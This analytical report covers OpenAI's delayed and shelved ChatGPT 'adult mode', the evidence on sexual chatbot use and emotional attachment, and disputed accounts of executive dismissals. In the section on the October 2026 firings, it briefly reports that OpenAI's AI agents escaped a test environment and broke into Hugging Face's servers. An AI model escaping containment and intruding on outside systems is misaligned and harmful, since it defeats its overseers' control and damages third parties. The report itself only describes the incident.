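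Some users describe sexual chat as compulsive. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) analyzed online posts by people who felt addicted to chatbots. Users said they were hooked partly because they could get exactly the sexual content they wanted. But posts about sexual content had no strong link to any one of the three addiction types in the title, including addiction to a chatbot as a companion. Someone can use a chatbot compulsively for erotica, much as people use pornography, without caring about the chatbot. That would still be a harm, but a different one from emotional reliance.

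Attachment may also begin with erotica and continue without it. *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences* describes users who came to a chatbot for sex and stayed for companionship, including one whose planned erotic role-play turned into a "touching platonic story." The evidence comes from a quick look at online forums, but if the pattern is common, adult mode could have led people into relationships they had not been looking for.

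Surveys mostly find that people who use AI for romance or sex are worse off. In an American survey, more frequent users had more depression and lower life satisfaction, according to PsyPost's *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health*. That survey covered chatbots, AI-generated sexual images and simulated social media partners, so the result isn't specific to conversation. In a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were in relationships, frequent users of AI companions had less stable relationships, according to Leodex's *Study*. But an unhappy relationship could just as well lead someone to use a chatbot.

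Other studies found benefits or little sign of harm. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyzed 1,506 posts from a forum for people with AI partners. About 71% mentioned no harm, and 9.5% mentioned emotional dependency or addiction. People with good experiences are probably more likely to post in a forum that celebrates AI relationships, so 9.5% is fairly high. A 2026 survey cited in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) linked attachment to a chatbot both to greater well-being and to a less clear sense of self.

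A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) argues that a responsive chatbot can temporarily relieve shame about sex. It also warns that heavy users could lose the skills and motivation that close human relationships require. Both effects are plausible, but there is little research on either.

### Loneliness and adult choice

Supporters of adult mode can reply that loneliness leads people to seek out sexual or romantic chats, rather than the other way around. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026), a survey of 361 adults, offers evidence for this. People with more anxiety about their relationships were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans. The same was true of lonelier people, mainly among those aged 18 to 24.

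But loneliness could be both a cause and a result of chatbot use. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* covers research that followed people over time and suggests such a cycle. Even if chatbots don't make anyone lonely, a product that attracts lonely people has more users who could be harmed if it handles them badly.

Supporters can also accept that the risk is real and argue that adults are entitled to take it. People are allowed to drink, gamble and stay in bad relationships, and most sexual chats probably do no lasting damage. This argument is good for users who know what they are risking, but weaker for adult mode in early 2026, because OpenAI could not have told users how likely they were to become dependent. Some participants in the British trial also came to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less, so a person who chooses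 to start may not still endorse the habit six months later.

### Studies that could separate cause from selection

A single survey can't separate the effect of sexual chat from differences in who chooses it. Following the same people for a year would be better, because it would show whether sexual chat came before the attachment. Even then, a divorce or an illness could lead to both.

The most informative study would recruit adults who already wanted explicit chat and randomly give half of them a chatbot that writes it. The other half would get an equally warm and attentive chatbot that leaves out the explicit detail. Because everyone would have wanted explicit chat, a later difference in attachment would come from the sexual content and not from who had signed up. The warmth would have to be equal because warmth affected attachment by itself in the British trial.

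OpenAI could also have released adult mode gradually, choosing at random which consenting adults got access first and comparing them with those still waiting. This would measure the effect of the whole feature, but it couldn't separate the effect of sexual chat from that of other changes, such as a more affectionate personality. Phang and colleagues wrote that users should have to opt in to experiments on their emotional well-being. The study would also need a plan for helping participants who got into trouble.

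Either study would have to be large. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, a trial of 1,000 ordinary users would include only one or two people with heightened attachment in a given week. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The rate may already be higher among adults who want sexual chat, which would reduce the number needed. Few universities could afford such a trial, but OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users to recruit from. It later cited the lack of evidence when it shelved adult mode.

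## How adult mode was delayed and then shelved

OpenAI missed two target dates for adult mode. Altman had promised it for December 2025, but that month Simo moved it to the first quarter of 2026 so that OpenAI could improve its age prediction. The December date may never have been realistic. Tangermann wrote that Altman's promise had surprised so many staff members and executives that an imminent launch was "out of the question."

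Storyboard18 reported that OpenAI was still testing age prediction when Simo gave the new date. In January, OpenAI started applying the software to ordinary accounts, a large part of what Simo had said must happen before adult mode launched. In February, the tech news site Android Authority found evidence that OpenAI was also developing a "Naughty chats" feature for adult mode.

### The delay in early March

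In early March 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson told technology journalist Alex Heath that the company was postponing the launch to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now." That work included improving ChatGPT's intelligence and personality, personalizing it and making it more proactive, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. OpenAI gave no new date. It said it still believed in "treating adults like adults," but that "getting the experience right will take more time," TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* reported.

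The spokesperson had given two explanations for the delay. One was that other projects were more urgent, which would mean adult mode was waiting for staff and attention. The other was that the experience wasn't right yet, which would mean the feature itself had problems. Android Authority accepted the first explanation and wrote that the team didn't appear to be "running into roadblocks." The Journal's mid-March article also pointed to the second. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI added that internal concerns and technical challenges had contributed to the delay.

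Summaries of that article also differ on how close the launch was. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had postponed the launch indefinitely but insisted adult mode was still coming. Tangermann wrote that OpenAI hoped to launch in "a month or so." Either way, the company was publicly committed to releasing the feature less than two weeks before shelving it.

### What OpenAI announced on March 26

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. The Next Web dated that report to Wednesday, March 25, but according to an Agence France-Presse story in The Star, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), OpenAI announced the hold on Thursday, March 26.

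OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would not decide on a release until it had done "long-term research" into how explicit chats and emotional attachment affect users. When Agence France-Presse asked for more, a spokesperson said the company had "nothing further to add."

Some headlines said that OpenAI had dropped the plan, which goes further than the company's statement, but the change was still bigger than the earlier delays. In early March, OpenAI still said it would release adult mode, and only the date was open. By March 26, it had not decided whether to release it at all. The company may have been less certain in early March than it sounded, because people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the earlier delay came amid internal debates over scrapping the feature entirely (Business Today, 2026).

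OpenAI's condition for reconsidering is also vague. None of the coverage describes a planned study, a deadline or a result that would persuade the company to go ahead. A trial large enough to detect an uncommon harm could take years, so adult mode could stay on hold for a long time even if OpenAI is sincere about the condition.

### The reasons and who gave them

| Reason | Who gave it |
|---|---|
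| Too little evidence on the effects of explicit chats and attachment to AI | OpenAI, to the Financial Times |
| A need to concentrate on core products | OpenAI, in early March and again to the Financial Times |
| Damage to OpenAI's reputation for little commercial gain | Some investors, as two unnamed people described their views |
| Conflict with OpenAI's mission, unhealthy attachment and exposure of minors | Employees, mostly unnamed, and one unnamed former senior employee |
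| Emotional reliance and access by minors | The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, according to the Journal |
| Trouble training models to write erotica without illegal content | Two unnamed people |
| Errors in age prediction | The Financial Times; OpenAI defended the system's accuracy |

OpenAI publicly gave only the first two reasons when it shelved the feature. People in or around the company described the other problems to reporters, and it is unclear how much each one affected the decision. No published account names the person who made it. The Next Web suggested that the investors' doubts "may have been the decisive objection," but cited nobody who took part in the decision.

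The investors had a recent example of the risk in Grok, which had generated illegal sexual material involving children. Users could still make sexualized images of people without their consent after xAI released a safety patch, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). OpenAI's text-only design would have prevented a scandal over images, but not one over a teenager's explicit conversations. The company already faced lawsuits over the deaths of vulnerable users, and that same week it listed them among the top risks to its business in a financial document for investors, The Next Web reported.

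The investors' other point, that adult mode had a "relatively small upside," could be true despite the demand for pornography. Axios cited figures from the analytics firm Semrush showing that the most visited porn site had 3.3 billion page views in February 2026, compared with 1.2 billion for Netflix. Those figures don't measure what OpenAI could have earned. People who visit a video site may not want written erotica, and many of those who do might already have been paying for ChatGPT.

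Engineers had two problems with training. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it harder than expected to make them write explicit material reliably. A model that refused too often would have annoyed paying adults without endangering anyone. The more serious problem was that engineers struggled to filter out illegal material. Only this second problem supports Beiermeister's reported concern about child-exploitation content, and only partly, because the reported examples are incest and bestiality.

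The Financial Times put the age-prediction error rate above 10%. The Next Web took this to mean that roughly one in ten users could be misclassified, which would include adults mistaken for minors. The Journal reported a similar figure for minors alone, saying the system had labeled 12% of them as adults. OpenAI said it was still working on accuracy, according to Engadget.

Reports also conflict on whether adult mode would have required proof of age. Business Today wrote that it "would likely require" users to verify that they were over 18, but The Next Web wrote that OpenAI relied on age prediction "rather than hard identity checks." The Next Web also noted that several American states had passed or proposed laws requiring platforms to verify age before showing adult material. Even an accurate estimate based on someone's behavior might not satisfy such a law.

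### The same week's other cuts

On March 24, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, its AI video app, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). It also scaled back Instant Checkout, which let people buy things inside ChatGPT. The Next Web reported that Sora had used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue, and that closing it ended a deal under which Disney had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

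OpenAI called projects like these "side quests." It wanted to focus on productivity tools, including a desktop "superapp" that would combine ChatGPT with the company's web browser and coding assistant, according to TechSpot. It was also preparing for a possible stock market listing as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, Business Today reported.

TechSpot reported that OpenAI planned to double its workforce to about 8,000, so it could probably have found engineers for adult mode if its leaders had still wanted the feature enough. When OpenAI said that other work had priority, it was therefore describing a choice about what was worth doing, and adult mode's risks might have factored into that choice.

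### The position in December 2026

Adult mode remains unreleased. In September, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported that it had no launch date but that OpenAI had not canceled the idea. No outlet appears to have reported a launch, a new date or a formal cancellation since then. On November 10, the newest entries on OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* page were for business customers.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least twice since Altman's announcement. On December 18, 2025, it added principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17, which it introduced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). It published another version on March 24, 2026, the day it announced Sora's closure. Axios observed that OpenAI framed its mission around access to AI in health, science, education and work, and included nothing resembling consumer entertainment.

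Neither announcement appears to have relaxed the rule on erotica for adults, and in September A Crítica found that ChatGPT could still refuse requests for explicit sexual content. The usage policies in force since November 20 still do not rule out adult mode.

With ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI has meanwhile built part of what adult mode would need. But Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that the teen version failed in five key areas in Common Sense Media's tests. Relaunching adult mode now would therefore raise many of the same questions about minors.

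### Sound objections or changed priorities

The decision to shelve adult mode gives some support to the people who had objected to it. OpenAI cited the lack of evidence on attachment, and the reported problems with illegal content and age errors resemble two of Beiermeister's reported concerns. But OpenAI may have decided that the risk needed more study without accepting that its critics were right.

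The timing, on the other hand, suggests that OpenAI's priorities had changed. The council objected unanimously in January, but OpenAI kept working toward a launch for about two more months. No report describes a new safety finding between the Journal's article in mid-March and the shelving later that month. OpenAI did begin closing or cutting back other consumer projects in that time, including Sora, which had nothing to do with erotic chat. Gus Hurwitz, who studies technology and competition at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, told Axios that he saw the shelving first as "simply a pure business decision," much like the closure of Sora.

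But business and safety are hard to separate here, because even investors who cared only about money would have had reason to take the safety objections seriously. Hurwitz added that OpenAI would not want to alarm potential investors with legal, regulatory or political uncertainty, and much of that uncertainty came from possible harm to minors and vulnerable adults. Jessica Ji, the Georgetown analyst who had earlier seen adult mode as a response to user demand, told Axios that public pressure over child safety and mental health had kept growing since Altman's announcement.

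The most plausible explanation is that adult mode became less useful to OpenAI, since its risks had been there for months. Axios wrote that Altman had announced the feature amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, which erotica might have helped reverse. By March, OpenAI was concentrating on business customers, who had little use for it. This would explain why the company continued despite the council's objections in January and stopped two months later, although nobody involved has confirmed it.

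If OpenAI publishes serious research on explicit chats and bases its decision about adult mode on the results, that would suggest that the lack of evidence really did matter to it. If it brings the feature back without such research, perhaps because a competitor is gaining users, its promise to study the effects will look more like a convenient way to drop an unwanted product.

None of this is direct evidence of why OpenAI fired Beiermeister. The company still planned to launch adult mode when it dismissed her, and it shelved the feature more than two months later, in March. That decision doesn't show what executives thought of her objections in January. OpenAI may have fired her for an unrelated reason even if she was right about adult mode, or it may have fired her over objections that it later came to share.

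## The competing accounts of why she was fired

OpenAI reportedly gave discrimination as its reason for firing Beiermeister. She denies the allegation, and OpenAI denies that any issue she raised was involved. Several commentators believe the discrimination complaint was a pretext for removing a critic of adult mode. Her denial could be true without the commentators' theory being true, and vice versa, though readers often merge the two.

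### OpenAI's account

An employer has to take a discrimination complaint seriously even when the accused person is senior, talented or in the middle of an argument about a product. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, requires employers to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination. A company that found a vice president responsible for discrimination and left her in charge of a team would be taking a serious risk with the people who worked for her. If OpenAI honestly reached such a finding about Beiermeister, her opposition to adult mode was no reason to keep her.

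The same account explains why OpenAI has disclosed so little: publishing the details could expose the man involved and any witnesses, and Beiermeister might sue for defamation. The company's silence doesn't support either side, because an employer would probably say about as much whether it had acted properly or had something to hide.

OpenAI's denial deserves some weight because it is so broad. The company said her departure was "not related to any issue she raised," which denies that her objections played even a small part. If she had sued, her lawyers could have demanded internal messages, and one message from an executive complaining about her opposition could have made the company look dishonest. A careful company would check for that risk before issuing such a denial. But a spokesperson may know only what the executives involved chose to pass on.

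Firing her was also a poor way to protect adult mode. Dismissing a prominent opponent shortly before the planned launch was bound to look suspicious once people learned of it, and a company concerned only with the launch might have preferred to overrule her and keep her on. But the dismissal stayed out of the news for about a month, and executives may have expected it never to become public.

OpenAI's praise for Beiermeister's "valuable contributions" doesn't necessarily contradict the report that it fired her for discrimination. Companies routinely say something kind about departing executives, and good work on policy doesn't rule out misconduct toward a colleague.

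### What Beiermeister denies

Beiermeister told the Journal on the record that she had not discriminated against "anyone," which is broader than a denial about one man. A false denial would have been risky, because OpenAI held whatever evidence there was and former colleagues could have contradicted her. No colleague appears to have done so publicly, though some may have kept quiet to protect their jobs. A person who had discriminated would also have a strong reason to deny it.

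Beiermeister and OpenAI may agree about what happened but disagree about why. Whether a decision is discriminatory depends on the reason for it. If a manager gives a project to one employee instead of another, for example, she can sincerely say that the employees' sex played no part in her choice, while the company sincerely concludes that it did. Nothing public shows whether Beiermeister's case was like this, but it could have been, so neither side is necessarily lying.

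Beiermeister does not appear to have said publicly, to the Journal or since, that OpenAI fired her in retaliation for raising concerns, a claim that would go further than her denial. Landymore, Gizmodo and Newser all quoted the denial, and none attributed a claim of retaliation to her. Their headlines or opening lines put the firing next to her opposition to adult mode or her safety role, which helps explain why readers assumed she had made one.

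In a contrasting lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI, former engineer Devin Kim claims to have been fired after repeatedly warning the company's leaders that Grok posed discrimination and public safety risks, according to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026). Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) contains two claims of retaliation under California's labor code, as well as claims of wrongful termination and of breaking the state's unfair competition law.

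The filing doesn't prove any of this, but Kim has publicly linked the dismissal to specific warnings and laws and asked a court to decide. Beiermeister does not appear to have done either.

### The argument that the complaint was a pretext

Commentators have accused OpenAI of firing Beiermeister because she opposed adult mode, a claim she has not made herself. Landymore called the episode "shady" and quoted a remark by Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, that tech executives could now "summarily fire anyone who speaks ill of their desire to have sex with robots." Merchant was joking, but he assumed that she was fired for her opposition, and he gave no evidence for this in the passage Landymore quoted.

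*OpenAI so Desperate to Pump Erotica It Fired Staff Who Objected*, a fiercely critical blog post by flyingpenguin, makes a fuller version of the argument. It contends that a company doesn't need to fire someone openly for objecting when it can use a false allegation of misconduct. The post describes Beiermeister's leave, the complaint and her dismissal as "a sequence, not a coincidence." It argues that OpenAI's denial gave the company cover while showing its remaining employees what happened to people who objected.

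Both conservative and progressive commentators were suspicious of the firing. The conservative site Townhall called the timing "suspect" in *OpenAI Fires Executive Who Warned About 'Adult Mode'*. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, used the case to argue for state AI laws in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026). Its policy director, Emily Peterson-Cassin, said that OpenAI had fired an executive who warned about its child-exploitation safeguards. The group's press release omitted the discrimination allegation, the competing explanation for the firing. Both Townhall and Demand Progress were reacting to the Journal's reporting and added no new evidence about the complaint.

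Their case is still worth taking seriously. Altman had publicly promised adult mode, and the head of the team that wrote OpenAI's usage rules was reportedly telling colleagues that the safeguards weren't good enough. The company fired her as the launch approached. If an executive wanted her gone, a discrimination complaint would have been a convenient reason to give, because outsiders can't easily check it.

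The timing of Beiermeister's firing is weaker evidence than it looks that the adult mode dispute caused it. OpenAI first raised the possibility of allowing erotica in May 2024, around the time she joined, and didn't shelve adult mode until March 2026, so a firing at any point in her time there would have come while the company was considering erotica. Any firing after Altman's announcement in October 2025 would also have come in the run-up to a planned launch.

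Townhall implied a closer connection between her warnings and her firing by writing that the firing came "right after she raised alarms." But it also reported that OpenAI fired her shortly after she returned from leave. Unless the leave was brief or she kept objecting during it, she would have had little time to raise alarms just before the firing. Townhall didn't date her warnings and, like WCBM, misquoted her denial, so it is not a strong source for the exact order of events.

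**Her criticism of Altman's project** gives OpenAI a possible motive, but it isn't obvious that the company needed to remove her. The product policy team had no known power to veto a launch. The Decoder reported that the members of the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI unanimously objected in January. OpenAI carried on with the project anyway, and it could have done the same despite her objections.

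Still, an executive can cause a company more trouble than an outside adviser can. Townhall noted that a chatbot able to write erotica would need documented risk assessments to satisfy regulators, as well as Apple and Google, which have strict rules on sexual content in apps. A head of product policy who wouldn't vouch for the safeguards could have been an obstacle to releasing it. Any written warnings from her could also have hurt OpenAI in court if adult mode had later harmed a teenager. But firing her would not have erased those warnings, and it might have made her more willing to talk about them.

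Landymore hinted that the women's mentoring program Beiermeister had reportedly started led to the complaint. Landymore added that the Trump administration was pressing companies over supposed discrimination against white people and over diversity programs, and that OpenAI was "very cozy" with the administration.

Her program for women had been running for about a year when OpenAI fired her. She was reportedly accused of discriminating against one colleague, not of setting up the program.

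The guess also fits badly with the theory that she was fired over adult mode. If OpenAI fired her because of the program, perhaps out of fear of the government, that might have been unjust, but adult mode would not have been the reason. The two fit together only if executives used a complaint about the program as an excuse to remove an opponent of adult mode. That is possible, but it requires two unsupported assumptions instead of one.

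Flyingpenguin treats the misconduct allegation as a sign of retaliation, arguing that companies hide retaliation that way, and treats OpenAI's denial as another sign. But an honest employer with a real complaint would also have cited misconduct and denied retaliating, so neither the allegation nor the denial shows which explanation is right.

Some commentators also argued that Beiermeister was right about the dangers of adult mode and concluded too quickly that OpenAI fired her for raising them. Townhall defended her concerns by citing a 2025 investigation in which the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative tested Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. In 50 hours of testing with accounts registered to children, the researchers recorded 669 harmful interactions, almost 300 of which they classified as grooming. Those results are a good reason to worry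 about sexual chatbots and minors, but they aren't evidence about whether Beiermeister discriminated against a colleague.

### Where the accounts conflict

The most basic disagreement is over whether Beiermeister discriminated against her colleague. The public has a secondhand account of an accusation and her denial, which is good evidence that someone accused her but not that the accusation was true. None of the coverage mentions a similar complaint against her at Palantir or Meta, but that doesn't settle the matter because companies rarely publicize such complaints. Accounts from people who worked for her would be better evidence.

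If Beiermeister did discriminate, OpenAI could still have chosen a response short of dismissal, such as a warning, training, or taking away her authority over staff. A company can arguably be stricter with a vice president than with a junior employee, because a vice president has power over more people's careers. But outsiders don't know how serious the alleged conduct was or how OpenAI has treated other managers accused of similar conduct. If OpenAI went straight to dismissal over something minor, that would suggest it had another reason to fire her. Serious or repeated discrimination would be more likely to explain the dismissal on its own.

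The commentators have better grounds for assuming that whoever fired her knew what she thought of adult mode. She had reportedly told colleagues. A senior executive usually has to approve the dismissal of a vice president, and would normally hear what the head of product policy thought of such a prominent launch. OpenAI's reference to "any issue she raised" is also evidence that the company knew she had raised some, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI gave the statement in February, when the Journal was already reporting on her objections.

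Executives at any large company know of many disagreements and don't fire most of the people involved, so an executive's knowledge of her objections wouldn't show that they were the reason she was fired. Her objections could also have led to her firing if an executive who had never heard of them relied on advice from a manager who resented them.

The hardest question is whether OpenAI would have fired her if she had said nothing about adult mode. The treatment of other critics counts slightly in OpenAI's favor. Newser reported that some staff members had also pushed back against the plan, and no outlet has reported that OpenAI fired any of them for it. The senior employee who told the Financial Times about leaving over the issue apparently chose to leave.

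But most of these critics are anonymous, so outsiders can't check what happened to them, and few of them are likely to have been as senior as Beiermeister. The council's members weren't employees. A better comparison would be an executive who supported adult mode and faced a similar discrimination complaint. If OpenAI had only warned that person, its explanation for firing Beiermeister would be much harder to believe, but no such case is publicly known.

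### If both motives played a part

Whether Beiermeister discriminated and whether her objections contributed to the firing are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Her objections played no part | Her objections played a part |
|---|---|---|
| **She discriminated** | OpenAI fired her for misconduct | OpenAI used real misconduct to remove a critic, or punished it more harshly because she was one |
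| **She did not discriminate** | OpenAI fired her because it wrongly believed the accusation | OpenAI used a false accusation to remove a critic, or believed it too readily because she was one |

Most of the public argument has been about two of these accounts, that OpenAI punished real misconduct or that it used a false accusation against a critic. The other two are also consistent with the known facts. If OpenAI wrongly but honestly believed the accusation, then she did not discriminate and her departure had nothing to do with the issues she raised, so both statements the Journal printed are true.

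Real misconduct and her objections could also both have mattered. Suppose three executives meet to discuss a complaint they all believe. Two think a warning would be enough, but one of those two is tired of arguing with her about adult mode and doesn't object when the third proposes dismissal. She might have kept her job if either the complaint or the arguments hadn't happened.

In that case, OpenAI's statement would be false, because it ruled out any connection between her firing and the issues she had raised. The commentators would also be wrong to describe the complaint as merely a cover. Beiermeister's denial would be false if the executives were right about what she had done.

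A mixture of motives is plausible, because people often have several reasons for a decision and may not know which was decisive. But this explanation needs evidence as much as the others do, such as messages in which executives discussed the complaint and adult mode together. It would also be hard to rule out, because an executive's irritation with a colleague can affect a decision without anyone writing it down.

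### Her career since, and her silence about the firing

Beiermeister's partnership at Founders Fund became public in July 2026, about six months after OpenAI fired her. She invests in startups working on AI infrastructure, AI agents, defense, energy and biotechnology, according to Slush.

The appointment suggests that the firm didn't consider the allegation disqualifying. It doesn't show that the allegation was false, because there is no sign that the firm investigated it or saw OpenAI's evidence. The partners may have trusted her account or relied on her reputation from earlier jobs. Peter Thiel co-founded both Founders Fund and Palantir, where she spent at least seven years, so people at the firm may have known her work long before she joined OpenAI.

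Founders Fund also has a stake in OpenAI, as Dotan (2026) reported in *Founders Fund's New Media Play*. Her move there doesn't show that she and OpenAI parted on decent terms, since a venture capital firm doesn't need permission from the companies it invests in to hire someone. Nor does it show that an investor with good connections to OpenAI doubted the allegation, since investors don't normally see a company's personnel files. The appointment does count against flyingpenguin's broader claim that Silicon Valley's powerful institutions discard people who raise safety objections, since one of them made her a partner within months. But OpenAI could have retaliated against her even if Founders Fund was happy to hire her.

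A game show that Founders Fund released in June 2026 is even less informative. It features Mafia, a party game in which most players try to identify the secret "mafia" members among them. Konduparty reported in The American Bazaar that Altman played in the first episode. Neither Konduparty nor Dotan named Beiermeister as a player, but neither claimed to list every player, and Founders Fund planned more episodes.

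Even if she did play with Altman, that would reveal little about why OpenAI fired her. People in the same industry often stay polite after a dispute, especially on camera. Altman's appearance is easy to explain without her, because Founders Fund invests in OpenAI and cast the show partly from founders in its network. Dotan wrote in early June that the filming had taken place "a few months back," so it may have happened before she joined Founders Fund.

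As of early December 2026, no interview with Beiermeister about the firing appears to have been published, and no news outlet appears to have reported a lawsuit or settlement. There could still have been a legal dispute, because reporters can miss court filings and companies often settle or arbitrate claims privately.

Her silence has several possible explanations. She may not believe that OpenAI retaliated against her, or she may believe it but lack proof. If she signed a confidentiality agreement, she may not be free to discuss the firing. She may also have decided, whether or not the accusation is true, that a public fight would keep it in the news and make her new job harder, particularly at a firm that has invested in OpenAI.

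## What other dismissals at OpenAI can show

If OpenAI had a habit of firing people who raised safety concerns, it would be more likely to have fired Beiermeister for that reason. Jasmine Wang, whom the company fired from its safety team in October 2026 along with two colleagues, has suggested that such a habit exists. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes her as writing that they "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances." Wang named nobody in the quoted remarks, so she may not have had Beiermeister in mind.

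The closest parallels are the October 2026 firings and two firings in April 2024. Both times, OpenAI's reported reason was that the employees had mishandled confidential information.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024

Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, citing a person with knowledge of the situation. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI more capable than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The reporters wrote that it wasn't clear what the two had leaked.

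Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its technology. After a security incident, he shared the memo with board members, and he said human resources gave him a warning for that. He said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. He described the alleged leak as a planning document on safety that he had checked for sensitive details and sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

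Aschenbrenner's account is the best support for a pattern. He raised his criticism internally, in a memo to the board, as Beiermeister reportedly did in remarks to colleagues, and he says OpenAI told him outright that the memo counted against him. But OpenAI denies this, and company politics could also have played a part. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had joined a failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November. The firings followed an internal power struggle, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

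Several other safety researchers resigned from OpenAI around the same time. The Decoder, summarizing a Vox article, reported at least seven departures since November 2023 and named seven people. Five of them resigned, including Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team together. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. His complaint is a reason to worry about the company's culture, but counting the resignations as firings would more than triple the number of people OpenAI dismissed.

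### Three safety researchers in October 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni worked on the investigation and on agreements between AI companies to keep their models "monitorable," meaning people can still check how the models reason. Wang was a program manager.

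OpenAI fired all three around the end of September. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), for the Associated Press. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. When TechCrunch asked which policies it meant, the company did not say, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

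The researchers replied on October 8 in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts on X. Each described a different situation:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
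- Balesni discussed his work on monitoring with people outside the company. The letter describes him coordinating this with board members and senior executives, and removing sensitive details from material before he shared it.

Balesni made the most direct accusation, writing on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation," Chan reported. The three were more cautious in their joint letter. They warned that their firings were making former colleagues afraid to speak and that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR, but they did not accuse the company of punishing them for raising concerns.

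OpenAI denied retaliating, saying in a statement quoted in AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) that it had never fired any employee for raising concerns. Taken literally, that covers Beiermeister, although the company wasn't discussing her case.

According to details that emerged later that month, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages could be a way to hide a leak, but many people who care about privacy use them routinely, and the messages that might have settled the question would have been deleted.

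OpenAI had reasons to be strict about secrecy at the time. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. But the researchers wrote that the company was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, they could have believed they were following the rules while OpenAI sincerely believed they had broken them.

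### How the cases compare with Beiermeister's

| | Beiermeister, January 2026 | Aschenbrenner, April 2024 | Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Harm to users and minors from adult mode, according to unnamed people | Weak security against theft of OpenAI's technology | Loss of the ability to monitor advanced models; outside auditors' access |
| Stated ground | Sex discrimination, according to unnamed people | Leaking, according to an unnamed person | Mishandling sensitive information, according to OpenAI's public statement |
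| Does the employee allege retaliation? | Not publicly | Yes | Balesni does explicitly; Wang has implied it |
| Public statements and documents | A short statement from each side | His interview; a short denial from OpenAI | The researchers' letter and posts; OpenAI's statement; a letter from members of Congress |

The cases differ most in the reason OpenAI gave for each firing. Sending a document to an outside researcher can be both a normal part of safety work and a breach of confidentiality, so Aschenbrenner and OpenAI could agree on much of what he did and still disagree about whether it justified firing him. The stated reason for firing Beiermeister, discrimination against a colleague, is unrelated to her opposition to adult mode. If OpenAI fired her for that opposition, it must have used the discrimination complaint as a pretext.

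Wang's case is the closest to an example of OpenAI using unrelated misconduct as an excuse to remove someone from its safety staff, because opening an executive's email has little to do with safety research. But it's unclear whether the email was only an excuse, since so far there is only her account of the incident and OpenAI's general claim that she broke its rules.

Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni all shared information or worked with people outside OpenAI, and the company may punish that harshly. Beiermeister reportedly voiced her objections to colleagues, and none of the reporting on her case suggests that she took them outside the company, so such a policy would not explain her firing.

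The October researchers also answered the accusations in far more detail than Beiermeister has. Their letter makes specific claims that outsiders can check, such as whether Wang asked IT to remove her access. Outsiders have nothing comparable to check in Beiermeister's case, so the later dispute can't supply the facts missing from hers.

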